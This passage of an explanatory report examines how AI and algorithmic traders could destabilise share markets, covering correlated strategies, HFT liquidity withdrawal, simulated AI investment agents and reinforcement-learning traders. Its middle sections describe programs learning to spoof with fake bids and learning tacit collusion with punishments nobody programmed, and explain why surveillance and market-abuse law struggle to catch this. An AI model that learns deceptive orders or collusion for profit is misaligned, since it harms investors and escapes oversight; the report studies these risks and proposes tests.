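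Adding more algorithms does not solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 algorithms provide about as much diversification as 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand would provide no more than two independent ones. At the first example's price impact of 0.2% per €10 million, a typical imbalance would move the price by 0.09% if the algorithms were independent and by 0.29% at a correlation of 0.5. With g at 0.6, the feedback loop would raise these moves to 0.22% and 0.72%.

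Correlation on ordinary days can also understate correlation in a crisis. Two programs may forecast prices quite differently, and so rarely make the same trades, but have the same loss limit. They will appear nearly independent until a fall in prices pushes both to that limit and they sell at the same time.

Separate firms' algorithms might act alike for several reasons. The high-frequency traders in the AFM's 2022 study used overlapping measurements of the order book. The AFM also pointed in 2026 to shared optimisation targets. Two firms that reward their programs for short-term profit at low risk may end up with similar strategies without seeing each other's code. Risk rules are often similar too, since many investors cut their holdings when volatility rises and measure volatility in much the same way.

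With AI agents, competing firms may also be using the same underlying model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents trained on overlapping data and similar models may settle on similar strategies even if their firms don't collaborate. By contrast, it describes correlated behaviour among people as always intentional. This overstates the difference, since investors who each follow a sensible loss limit can all sell on the same afternoon without meaning to act together.

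In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that if many agents share one model, their average loss in the worst cases cannot drop below a certain floor, however many agents there are. The variance formula has the same limit, because adding algorithms cannot remove the variance that comes from their common component. Their argument applies mainly to slower agents, because language models are too slow to run inside the fastest trading programs. Mathematics alone cannot establish how large the common component is in real trading.

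### How a fall reaches other markets

An index future is a contract on the later value of a share index. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange, and many ETFs hold all the shares in an index. The prices of both normally stay close to the value of the underlying shares because arbitrageurs trade whenever they differ.

Suppose heavy selling pushes a future on the CAC 40, the index of 40 large French companies, 0.3% below the value implied by the shares. An arbitrage program buys the future and sells the 40 shares, which spreads the selling to 40 order books. Similarly, if the price of an ETF drops below the value of the shares it holds, an arbitrageur can buy the fund and sell those shares. The process also works in reverse, so a fall that starts in the shares can spread to the future and the fund.

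Arbitrageurs support the price in the market where the selling began by buying there and selling elsewhere. This often reduces the largest fall by spreading the selling across more order books. The danger arises when the other order books are also thin, or when arbitrageurs stop buying because they cannot rely on completing both sides of the trade.

The French regulator, the AMF, studied trading in CAC 40 shares from November 2015 to July 2016. Its *Study of the behaviour of high-frequency traders on Euronext Paris* (2017) found that high-frequency trading firms' share of trading rose from 58% to 65% when the US market opened in the afternoon. The firms also became more likely to trade immediately at available prices. The AMF thought arbitrage was the most likely reason for these changes, and for the firms' greater presence in shares that belonged to more than one index.

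A price fall can spread from one share to another without arbitrage if market makers use the first share's price to decide what to bid for the second. This is prudent, because a fall in one bank's shares may well contain information about other banks. But bids for the second share can then disappear before anyone has sold it.

*High frequency trading and co-movement in financial markets* (Malceniece, Malcenieks and Putniņš, 2018) provides evidence from 12 European share markets on how high-frequency trading (HFT) affects co-movement between shares. It uses the arrival of Chi-X, a fast trading venue that attracted HFT firms. Chi-X began trading different groups of shares on different dates between 2007 and 2009, so the study could compare shares that were already trading there with shares that were not. This comparison helps separate the effect of HFT from that of the financial crisis, which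 affected both groups.

"High Frequency Trading and Comovement in Financial Markets" found that a one-standard-deviation increase in high-frequency trading (HFT) raised the co-movement of share prices by about a fifth of its average level. The co-movement of liquidity rose by about two fifths, making shares more likely to become illiquid together. The paper attributed 56% of the effect on prices to HFT firms following correlated strategies and about a third to market-wide news reaching prices faster, which is mostly a benefit because it makes prices more accurate. HFT also narrowed spreads by almost half, making shares cheaper to trade on an average day.

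A second invented example shows why such links matter for stability. A 1% fall in either of two shares triggers selling that lowers the same share by another 0.4% and the other share by 0.3%. Without the link between them, the feedback formula turns an initial 0.5% drop in the first share into a total fall of 0.83%. With the link, the first share falls by 1.11% and the second by 0.56%. The loop becomes unstable when the two effects of a 1% fall add up to 1% or more, even though each share might look safe on its own.

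### A simulation of AI investment agents

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates an "agentic wealth layer", a population of many AI agents that manage portfolios for individual clients, to study what happens when the agents share models and risk rules. These are investment agents, not high-frequency traders. The simulation runs in daily steps and has no order book, so it can help explain selling over several days but not a crash that lasts seconds.

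Each agent forms a view of 20 shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the agent's model provider, and the rest reflects the individual client. The agent then chooses a portfolio, applies automatic risk rules and trades. In the standard set-up, half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and three in ten cut theirs by half once the client's losses pass 15%. Clients also talk to their agents more often after large market moves, which leads to more trading.

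Kohli based the simulation partly on real data. Share returns came from 8,312 trading days for 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and price impact followed the square-root rule. One provider served 80.5% of the agents, matching its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli used an estimate by Ross and colleagues that about 48% of the variation in AI models' views is common to all of them. The agents managed 5% of the stock market in the standard case and from 1% to 15% in others. They followed programmed rules, and none was a language model.

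Judged by their views alone, the agents behaved like about two independent investors, no matter how many clients they had. Dividing the clients evenly among a very large number of providers would raise that figure from about two to only 3.5, because the providers' models agree so often.

However, this monoculture did not cause market-wide selling. Kohli's main measure was the five-day fall in the share index that the agents' own trading caused in the worst 1% of cases. It was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market, and it did not increase when fewer providers served them. An agent with a negative assessment of one share usually sells it to buy another. Shared assessments therefore moved individual share prices but had little effect on the index.

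Synchronised risk rules moved the index because many agents cut their holdings on the same day when volatility rose. The loss measure increased from 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market to 2.2% when they managed 15%. The measure was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed clients monthly on different days.

Provider concentration mattered when a single provider's information was wrong. In one experiment, a provider's agents received falsely pessimistic information for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the bad information, having ten of them did not reduce the fall.

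The finding on monoculture therefore depends on what the agents disagree about. In normal conditions, their views are mainly about which shares to prefer. If a common model led all the agents to leave shares altogether, it would cause market-wide selling, much as the false information did.

Kohli also tested several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the loss measure |
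|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear change |
| Large random variations in agents' views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk limits and settings | −52% |
| Last three remedies together | −63% |

Adding random variations made things worse because the agents traded far more. It also left clients worse off, whereas the three remedies combined had no measurable cost to them. The best remedy depended on the risk rule. Varying the settings worked well when agents reacted to volatility, because they no longer all reacted at the same point, but slower trading worked better when they reacted to losses.

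Kohli replayed real price histories with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 Covid-19 fall, originally 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedies reduced the additional fall to 2.5 points. The same trading rules can be fairly harmless in a slower decline. In 2008 and 2022, the agents did not deepen the final low because they sold early and had begun buying back before prices reached the bottom.

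The feedback loop, in which selling sets off more selling, did less damage than the first formula might suggest, partly because the square-root rule makes each additional sale less harmful. Most of the damage came from the size of the simultaneous selling. Kohli's index for predicting severe falls worked equally well with and without an estimate of g. But liquidity could change the result. In one set of tests, the simulated markets stayed stable when market stress could at most double price impact, but a third of them collapsed when Kohli raised the limit to triple.

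The standard loss measure was 1.4% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another with apparently the same settings, so small differences between these results mean little. The simulation also leaves out arbitrageurs and other traders who could anticipate the agents' selling. They might soften the fall by buying or worsen it by selling first. The results are better evidence about which remedies to try than about how far European shares would fall.

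### Traders with other strategies

Many participants in real markets do not sell when prices fall. A pension fund may hold a share for ten years and a high-frequency trader for ten seconds. Because their horizons differ, the same price drop can lead one to sell and the other to buy, which makes a trade between them possible.

High-frequency traders also tend to reverse their own positions quickly. In *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*, Benos, Brugler and colleagues (2016) studied 92 large British shares on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012. In a given share, the average high-frequency firm switched between being a net buyer and a net seller about seven times a day. Its net purchases or sales over the day were 16% of its trading volume, compared with 35% for investment banks. A firm that sells and soon buys back adds less to a long decline than its volume suggests,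 although its selling could still matter during a fall lasting seconds.

The same study used some 25 million trades to test whether HFT firms act alike, by checking whether one firm's buying or selling predicted the next trades of others. It did among the ten largest HFT firms. If each had just sold 100 shares at the prices on offer, the group's selling in the next trade would be about 50 shares higher. The ten largest investment banks showed little such pattern.

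Benos and colleagues concluded that HFT firms were usually reacting to the same genuine information, although their correlated trading appears to support the case for herding. If the firms had pushed a price too low by copying one another, it should have bounced back. Instead, the price change was permanent after correlated trading by HFT firms, whereas the price tended to reverse after correlated trading by banks.

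That is a serious reply to the claim that similar algorithms are dangerous in themselves. In the first formula, selling does some good when it brings the price to its new value sooner, and a fall caused by real news is not a malfunction. However, the result is an average over four months of mostly ordinary trading, so correlated selling could still be useful on almost every day and harmful on a few. Laboratory experiments can examine this more directly by controlling what traders know.

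Contrarian buyers are a strong defence against a fall that lasts days but a weaker one against a sudden fall. An investor who thinks a share is cheap after a 5% fall may need several minutes to notice, check for news and place an order, and fast programs can go through many rounds of selling in that time. Buyers avoid this delay if they have already left bids in the order book or their own programs react quickly.

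### Whether fast traders withdraw under stress

The feedback loop is most dangerous when liquidity shrinks as selling grows. European studies can test whether this happens, but mostly for high-frequency trading in general, without separating out programs that use machine learning.

*Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2019) found that liquidity decreases after volatile periods and price trends. In its simplified model of an order book, weak feedback left the market stable, but strong feedback made a liquidity crisis certain. *Non-parametric Estimation of Quadratic Hawkes Processes for Order Book Events* (2020) measured a similar effect in futures on the EURO STOXX index and on German government bonds between September 2016 and February 2020. Past price movements reduced the flow of liquidity on average, mostly through higher volatility, but neither paper identified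 which traders withdrew.

The AMF, which could distinguish HFT firms from other traders, found that HFT firms supplied about 80% of the shares on offer at the three best buying and selling prices. Between November 2015 and February 2016, expected volatility increased by half and the amount on offer fell by about 30%. HFT firms still supplied about 80% of it, so they and other traders had reduced their offers by similar proportions.

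By contrast, HFT firms removed about 40% of their orders before scheduled economic announcements at the usual time of 2:30 p.m., and 80% before the ten that moved prices most. Other traders hardly reacted. The HFT firms generally returned within minutes. A market maker gains little by offering a fixed price moments before important news, but anyone who must trade at that moment faces a much thinner order book.

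HFT firms withdrew less than other traders after an unexpected shock, however. On 3 December 2015, the *Financial Times* wrongly reported on Twitter that the European Central Bank had left interest rates unchanged, and the CAC 40 briefly fell by 0.56%. The amount that HFT firms offered near the best prices dropped by 42%, while the amount from other traders dropped by 76%, probably because those traders could not update their orders fast enough.

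The most severe test in the AMF's data was 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU. Early in the day, HFT firms offered only about a third of their usual amount. Other traders doubled theirs at the best prices, but the total amount on offer was still 45% below normal. The spread was six times as wide as in the preceding weeks.

If price impact is inversely proportional to order book depth, which is only a rough rule, a 45% reduction in depth makes it about 1.8 times as large. In the first invented example, this would raise g from 0.6 to about 1.1 and make the fall unstable. The CAC 40 did not behave that way. It opened 7.6% down after trading halts in most of its shares, reached a low of 10.25% down and closed 8.04% down. Large buy orders from slower traders supported the market in the early afternoon. Withdrawal by HFT firms was not enough to cause a runaway fall, even on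 a day of very heavy trading.

Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, studied shorter falls. Designated market makers agree with an exchange to post bids and offers for most of the day in return for lower fees. Using 2013 orders in 37 large French shares, the researchers found 148 episodes in which a price dropped unusually steeply for its volatility. The average fall was 1.35%, and the typical episode lasted 9.5 minutes.

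In the 121 episodes that affected one share or only a few, designated market makers supplied liquidity. Those belonging to investment banks gave the strongest support, buying throughout the fall. The other 27 episodes happened on 17 April and 3 September, when 14 and 13 shares respectively fell sharply. On those days, the initial selling came mainly from investment banks' own trading desks. The market makers joined the selling in the middle and later stages, while slower traders bought.

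This is the closest European evidence to the chain at the start of the section. Market makers helped when the problem was local but added to the selling when it was widespread, which is when systemic risk matters. Prices partly recovered after each widespread fall, by 0.78% on average, a sign that they had dropped too far. But two days are a very small sample, and one of them came after the French government announced budget cuts and lower growth forecasts. Most of the price change was permanent, so the market makers may largely have been reacting to information.

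An FCA research note examined brief crashes and rallies in FTSE 350 shares between January 2014 and June 2015. On average, "hybrid" firms rather than HFT firms appeared to drive the extreme movements. Hybrid firms mainly trade for clients but may use technology similar to that of HFT firms. Barnes, in *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes*, reported that HFT firms also made the events worse and profited from them. Any account of the feedback loop should therefore include execution algorithms.

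Evidence from German government bond futures is consistent with the French share data. Hautsch, Noé and Zhang (2017), in *The Ambivalent Role of High-Frequency Trading in Turbulent Market Periods*, found that HFT firms posted competitive prices around economic announcements but widened their spreads just beforehand. After the Brexit vote, the firms shifted from market making towards aggressive bets on the direction of prices, which did not always make money.

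Results from outside Europe are mixed. According to Bellia and colleagues' summary, an American study by Brogaard and colleagues found that HFT firms supplied liquidity on average during extreme price movements but took it when several shares moved at once. *Do Proprietary Algorithmic Traders Withdraw Liquidity during Market Stress?* (Nawn and Banerjee, 2019) found that in India, firms trading algorithmically with their own money did not supply less liquidity even after periods of high market-wide volatility, and supplied more when an individual share had been volatile.

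Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define an extreme movement. The American study selected the largest price changes over ten seconds, while Bellia and colleagues looked for steady falls that might last many minutes. The two methods mostly identified different events when applied to the same French data. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, by Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, also concluded that the choice of method is critical. In their sample, HFT firms did not start the price shocks but made them worse as they unfolded.

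## Checking whether self-learning traders collude or manipulate prices

Few firms seem to have used programs trained by reinforcement learning in live markets, and none in the AFM's 2022 sample did, so past trading data are a poor guide to how these programs behave. Researchers have therefore studied them mainly in simulations, looking for harmful behaviour that nobody programmed. A program might learn to place misleading orders, or several programs might each learn to compete less hard than they could, which economists call tacit collusion.

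Collusion and price manipulation can both arise from the reward a trader learns from. Designers usually reward profit, and the reward is the same whether the profit comes from forecasting well or from misleading other traders.

### How a program could learn to spoof

According to Cornerstone Research's *The Legal and Economic Implications from Recent UK Spoofing Cases*, spoofing usually involves placing fake orders, often large ones, on one side of the market while trying to complete a genuine order on the other. The trader then cancels the fake orders. Spoofing works on programs that forecast prices from the balance of bids and offers, as many machine-learning models do.

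In a hypothetical example, a program has 1,000 shares to sell. During training it tries random actions, including placing a bid for 5,000 shares a few cents below the best bid. Other firms' models predict a price rise based on the added bid, so their programs buy, and the learning program sells its shares for 2 cents more than usual. It then cancels the bid. The extra €20 raises the program's estimate of the value of this sequence, so it learns to repeat the sequence more often without needing a concept of deception.

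Spoofing is risky because somebody may sell to the false bid before the program cancels it. Suppose this happens once in 50 attempts, and the program loses 10 cents a share selling the 5,000 shares. The €500 loss averages €10 per attempt, so spoofing still pays. If the designer also subtracts €1,000 from the program's reward whenever it ends up with that many unwanted shares, the average deduction rises to €30 per attempt, and spoofing no longer increases the reward.

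In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) found the same relationship in a model of an order book. The more willing a market maker was to hold unwanted shares, the more often the learning algorithm's best strategy involved spoofing. An ordinary choice about risk can therefore affect whether a program manipulates the market.

Fines can discourage spoofing too. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against an expected fine and spoofs less as the fine increases. But a real fine would arrive long after training, so a program cannot learn from it unless the designer includes a penalty in the reward. The designer then needs a rule that separates spoofing from normal market making, in which programs also cancel many orders.

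There is little evidence from live markets. In May 2021 the FCA said its surveillance algorithm had flagged one firm's trading algorithm. After the FCA intervened, the firm adjusted the algorithm to avoid "undue influence on the market", according to WilmerHale's *The risk of market abuse in algorithmic trading* (2021). The FCA gave few details, so the case does not show whether the algorithm had learned its behaviour or was following fixed rules.

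The FCA warned in a later report on emerging risks that existing systems may fail to recognise manipulation that arises unintentionally when several AI agents interact, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. Its examples, which included spoofing and collusion, were scenarios rather than experimental results.

### Why informed traders gain from restraint

The experiments on collusion are more detailed. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports experiments with traders who know something that the rest of the market does not. In an invented example of what such traders could gain by trading less, two of them know that a share is worth €1.20 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by 1 cent.

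| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | €0.80 | €16 | €16 |
| 30 | 30 | €0.60 | €18 | €18 |
| 40 | 30 | €0.70 | €20 | €15 |

When both traders buy 40 shares, neither can gain by changing only its own order. This Nash equilibrium is the competitive benchmark. In a cartel, each would buy 30, which raises the price less and earns each of them €2 more. But either one could then raise its profit to €20 by going back to 40, at the other's expense. The cartel lasts only if something keeps the traders from taking that gain. It also makes the price less accurate, because the price moves only 60 cents towards the true value instead of 80.

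Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which a new asset trades once each period and then pays out its true value, much like an option on its last day. In the standard set-up, two learning traders know the value in advance but cannot see each other's orders. Noise traders buy or sell at random, and another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders of the learning traders and noise traders, and sets a price that keeps both its holdings and its pricing errors small.

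The traders use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. A situation here consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 3,100 such situations and 15 possible order sizes, each trader's table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + ρ × best value in the next situation)

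α is 0.01, so the latest result gets a weight of 1%, and ρ is 0.95, so future profits count almost as much as current ones. The programs choose orders at random at first, then increasingly pick the order with the highest value in the table. Each of the 1,000 simulations per market ran until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

The study measured collusion on a scale from 0, the competitive profit, to 1, the cartel profit. In a market with little noise trading, the average was about 0.75, but the traders' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. These figures are compatible because even a perfect cartel may earn little more than competing traders, as in the invented example, where it earns only 12.5% more.

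### Learned punishment and flawed learning

Dou and colleagues tested what kept the traders from competing by forcing one of them to trade more aggressively for a single period. That trader earned more, and the other lost money. In the next period, both traded aggressively and did worse than usual, then largely returned to restraint. This pattern works like a punishment, although neither program was instructed to punish.

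The traders could detect a deviation only through prices, so an accidental price move could also trigger the punishment. Adding a random order equal to about 0.25% of a trader's usual order had no effect, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading. Collusion disappeared when the traders could no longer see the previous price.

Heavy noise trading also prevented punishment, because the price revealed too little about what the other trader had done. When the researchers forced one trader to deviate, the other did not react. Yet profits stayed well above the competitive level.

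The cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. Suppose a program tries a large order and noise traders happen to push the price against it. The loss lowers the order's value in the table, so the program avoids that order and may never correct the underestimate. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order and soon corrects the overestimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and luck affects the results of large orders more. Both programs end up trading cautiously, which happens to raise their joint profits.

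| | Learned punishment | Flawed learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy noise trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Response to a deviation | A burst of aggressive trading | None |
| Effect of more noise trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of caring less about future profits | Less collusion | Little change |
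| Effect of more learning traders | Less collusion, from four traders upwards | Less collusion |

Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. They need different remedies because hiding some price information might disrupt punishment but would not correct a program's mistaken estimate that large orders lose money.

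### Market makers that stop undercutting each other

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) instead uses the learning programs as market makers. Two programs offer to sell one share to a client, who takes the lower offer or declines both. The share is worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The client knows which, and also has private reasons for wanting the share more or less. The programs have neither piece of information. They learn only from their own profits and cannot take past prices into account, so they cannot punish each other.

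The average value of the share is 2, but a market maker that sold at 2 would lose money, because clients buy more often when the share is worth 4. The competitive price, at which the expected profit is zero, is 2.68. Each program chose among 139 prices using Q-learning, with the same α of 0.01 but no term for future profits. It quoted prices to a million clients in each of 1,000 simulations.

At the end of training, the average price was 4.97. The markup over the share's average value was 2.97, more than four times the competitive markup of 0.68. The final price was above the competitive price in every simulation.

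Either program could have earned more by slightly undercutting the other. If both charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average. A program that cut its price to 4.90 would win every sale and earn an average of 0.59. This gain was hard to detect because the profit from a single client at that price might be zero, 0.90 or 4.90, with a standard deviation of 1.71. The programs tried each price at random only about 90 times, and an average of 90 such results has a standard error of about 0.18, which is large compared with the 0.29 gain. The other program's prices also keep changing during training, which makes the gain even harder to detect.

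Prices in these simulations were more competitive when there were more market makers, and much more competitive when the programs never stopped experimenting. They were less competitive when clients' private reasons for trading varied more, because this made profits noisier. Surprisingly, the markup above the competitive price was smaller when clients knew more than the market makers did, apparently because this made the profit from undercutting less variable.

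A firm may not profit from making its program experiment more to take business from its competitor. Colliard and colleagues tested eight alternative settings for one program, and none reliably increased its profit. A program that learned to undercut gained for a while, but its competitor then cut its price too, and both earned less.

### Objections from real markets

The main objection is that these programs needed a very long time to learn in markets that never changed. Dou and colleagues' traders took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to learn. If each period lasted a second, the shortest training would take about two and a half years of exchange hours and the longest more than 6,000 years. Real markets would change many times before the training finished.

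Firms can avoid the wait by training programs in simulated markets, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But in the study's experiments, the programs learned together, each adapting to the other. A real firm cannot put its competitors' actual programs into its simulator, and programs trained separately might not settle into the same restraint when they trade against each other.

Newer methods learn much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more advanced kind of reinforcement learning that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. Two sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, 400 times faster than the quickest case in the trading experiment. In 36% of the simulations, the sellers learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. However, Frick studied sellers of ordinary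 products with constant costs and predictable demand, a far easier setting than a stock exchange.

In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table, and their competing market makers also settled on spreads above the competitive level. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to Q-learning, but this evidence also comes from a model.

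The effect of noise depends on how the collusion arises. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of earlier work, noted that some collusion by Q-learning programs did not survive noise, and that better exploration might make collusion harder. In the trading experiments, noise also undermined collusion sustained by learned punishment, but collusion that came from flawed learning became more profitable as noise increased.

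Competition is another reason to doubt that learning programs can keep spreads wide, because a new firm can offer better prices and take their business. Adding participants reduced collusion in both lines of experiment. Colliard and colleagues also cite Canadian share trading, where Brogaard and Garriott found that spreads fell gradually as high-frequency market makers entered. Standard theory predicts that two competitors are enough to remove the excess profit, so a gradual fall fits the learning model better. It does not show that those firms used learning programs.

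However, a newcomer may not want a price war. Colliard and colleagues found that a rational, forward-looking dealer facing one learning program had no incentive to undercut it consistently, because doing so would eventually drive both to zero profit. The dealer did better by keeping prices high and taking most of the business. This argument is much weaker with ten competitors, because each has more business to win from the others.

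Live systems also have hard-coded limits. A firm can cap the size of its program's orders, restrict the program's actions or avoid using reinforcement learning for orders altogether. Such limits could prevent much learned spoofing, for example by barring a program from placing large bids while it is trying to sell. They do less against tacit collusion, in which programs trade too little or quote too cautiously, because most risk limits stop a program from trading too much.

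Self-learning traders may have few opportunities to collude or manipulate prices while reinforcement learning remains rare in live trading. But the law firm Sidley (2024) reported that some firms were exploring reinforcement learning for systems that could carry out investment decisions with minimal human oversight.

### When weaker competition becomes a systemic risk

Wide spreads are mainly a cost to investors. If a pension fund pays an extra cent for each share, its members lose money, but the market keeps working. Higher margins could make market makers more resilient, since one that earns twice the spread needs half as much trading to recover the same loss.

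The risk becomes systemic if liquidity also becomes more fragile. Once the programs were trained, Colliard and colleagues suddenly made the share's value more uncertain, which made selling it riskier. The average markup rose from 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients and fell only gradually after the shock ended. When they made the value less uncertain, the markup did not fall. The programs change their price when bad news lowers the profit from it, but good news raises that profit, so they keep the price. In a real market, programs like these would withdraw liquidity quickly and restore it slowly.

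The programs also overreacted to trades. In a version with two successive clients, the competitive price rose from 2.8 to 3.4 after the first client bought. The learning programs raised their price from 4.80 to 5.80, a price impact two thirds larger. If programs overreacted to selling by the same proportion, the feedback measure g in the earlier example would rise from 0.6 to 1.0, the point at which a price fall no longer fades.

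The overreaction arose because the programs had less practice at pricing after a purchase. Colliard and colleagues suggest that the same lack of practice could make liquidity disappear after rare events and might help explain flash crashes. This is plausible, since a program trained mostly on ordinary days has little experience of the days that matter for systemic risk.

Many market makers could make these pricing errors at once if their programs run the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that such programs may share mistakes. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues noted that all their traders used identical algorithms and settings, and that this similarity helped collusion emerge but was not strictly necessary.

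The punishments are less alarming than they sound. Dou and colleagues' traders punish a deviation by trading more heavily on what they know, roughly as competitive traders would. Many programs doing this at once could cause a burst of one-sided orders, but the orders would tend to move the price towards its true value.

Learned spoofing could be more dangerous. If half the bids near the current price are false and disappear when selling starts, a sale will move the price about twice as far as one would expect from the order book. Market makers and risk managers would overestimate the market's liquidity until selling began. None of the experiments shows how common spoofing would have to be before it could deepen a crash.

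### Why market-abuse law fits poorly

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK has kept in its own version, defines manipulation largely by its effects. An order that gives a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price can count as manipulation even if nobody meant to mislead, and a firm cannot escape responsibility by blaming its program. In principle, the law can therefore cover spoofing that a trading program learns by itself.

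Manipulation is hard to prove because a cancelled bid is lawful if a market maker placed it in good faith and then changed its mind, but misleading if it was never genuine. Investigators therefore still look for intent. Leonard (2024), in *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations*, observes that the most obvious way to establish intent is to ask the trader, although traders may have forgotten or may lie. Where other evidence is missing, Leonard adds, the FCA may infer intent from a pattern of orders that has no legitimate explanation.

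Checking for manipulation can take years even when the traders are human. In July 2025 the UK's Upper Tribunal directed the FCA to fine and ban three bond traders for spoofing. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell win for FCA in spoofing case* noted that it is hard to demonstrate a genuine intention to trade so long after the event, when memories have faded.

A learning program has no intention that it could later report, and its designer may not have known what it would do. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, notes that surveillance relies on identifiable people, their communications and their intent, which are harder to establish when a program acts within its mandate. But a program is easier to investigate than a person in one respect, because if the firm has kept the right version and its data, an investigator can run it again and check whether it still places the large bids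 when it has nothing to sell.

The law is even harder to apply to tacit collusion. A trader who places a smaller order sends no false signal and may only be trying to limit its price impact. Competition law generally requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms. Dou and colleagues argue that because enforcement focuses on communication and evidence of shared intent, it leaves collusion by AI largely unaddressed.

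Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that there is no collusion to punish without agreement or intent. That reading of the word is reasonable, and especially persuasive for flawed learning, in which the programs do not respond to each other's deviations. Dou and colleagues instead use an economic definition, under which traders collude if their profits exceed the competitive level and a trader could make a short-term gain at the others' expense. Investors face the same costs under either definition, but a court would need a reason to hold a firm liable for them.

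Firms could catch some of this behaviour by testing programs before use, without having to establish what anyone intended. A firm could make a simulated competitor deviate and see whether its own program retaliates, or check whether the program's cancelled orders consistently help its trades on the other side. In a 2025 review, however, the FCA found that firms' simulation tests were often unsophisticated and tended to check whether algorithms worked properly rather than whether they might behave abusively, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

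## Testing AI traders for herding in simulated markets

Prices fall furthest when many programs sell at once, so it matters whether AI traders tend to take the same side. Trading records alone rarely show why traders sell together. If twenty firms sell in the same minute, they may have copied one another, read the same bad news or needed cash. Researchers can separate these causes in a simulation because they decide what each trader knows.

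### How researchers build a test

Researchers first choose the agents, which may be reinforcement-learning programs, language models with written instructions, or traders that follow fixed rules. A market rule, which can be anything from one equation to a full order book, turns the agents' decisions into prices or payoffs. The researchers then add a shock, such as a bad headline or a rumour that only some agents hear. They also need a comparison, usually people who took the same test or a theory of what a sensible trader would do. Finally, they measure how often the agents' decisions coincide.

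Choosing a measure of herding is difficult. If 20 agents each decided whether to buy or sell by tossing a coin, at least 15 would sell in about 2% of rounds, so a rate of 30% would suggest correlated behaviour. But if all 20 have just read that a company lost its largest customer, each may have good reason to sell. Many economists therefore reserve the word "herding" for traders who ignore their own information and follow others, so by their definition a rush of selling can occur without herding.

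*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) has a helpful control for isolating the effect of imitation, although its traders follow fixed rules and involve no AI. Some traders place random orders around the share's true value, while herders follow the recent price trend. Separate settings control the proportion of herders and how strongly they respond to the trend. When the response is set to zero, herders still place orders near the current price but buy or sell at random. Any instability that remains comes from replacing the other traders with herders, and the instability that disappears comes from imitation.

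### Fund investors that learn to run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared AI investors that learn by trial and error with AI investors that run on a language model. Both kinds can withdraw money from a fund. The ECB's research bulletin published the experiment in May 2026 as *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, and the details are in the working paper, *Ex Machina*. The investors do not trade shares, but the experiment matters for share markets because a fund that faces many withdrawals has to sell what it owns.

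In the experiment, 50 investors each own one share of the fund. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem, which means taking their money out, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund sells in a hurry and at a poor price, so it must give up assets worth 1.25 to pay each investor who leaves. The investors who stay bear this cost:

payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

W is the number who redeem, and θ is the strength of the fund's investments, which the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems but only 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do, and staying and redeeming pay the same if 20 others redeem. Redeeming is always better below a θ of 0.5, and staying is always better above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many others redeem.

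The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning, the same basic method as in the collusion experiments. They trained for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The other investors ran on DeepSeek's R1 model. Each of the 30 received the same description of the fund in a separate request, with the model's randomness set to the minimum. The researchers repeated this three times.

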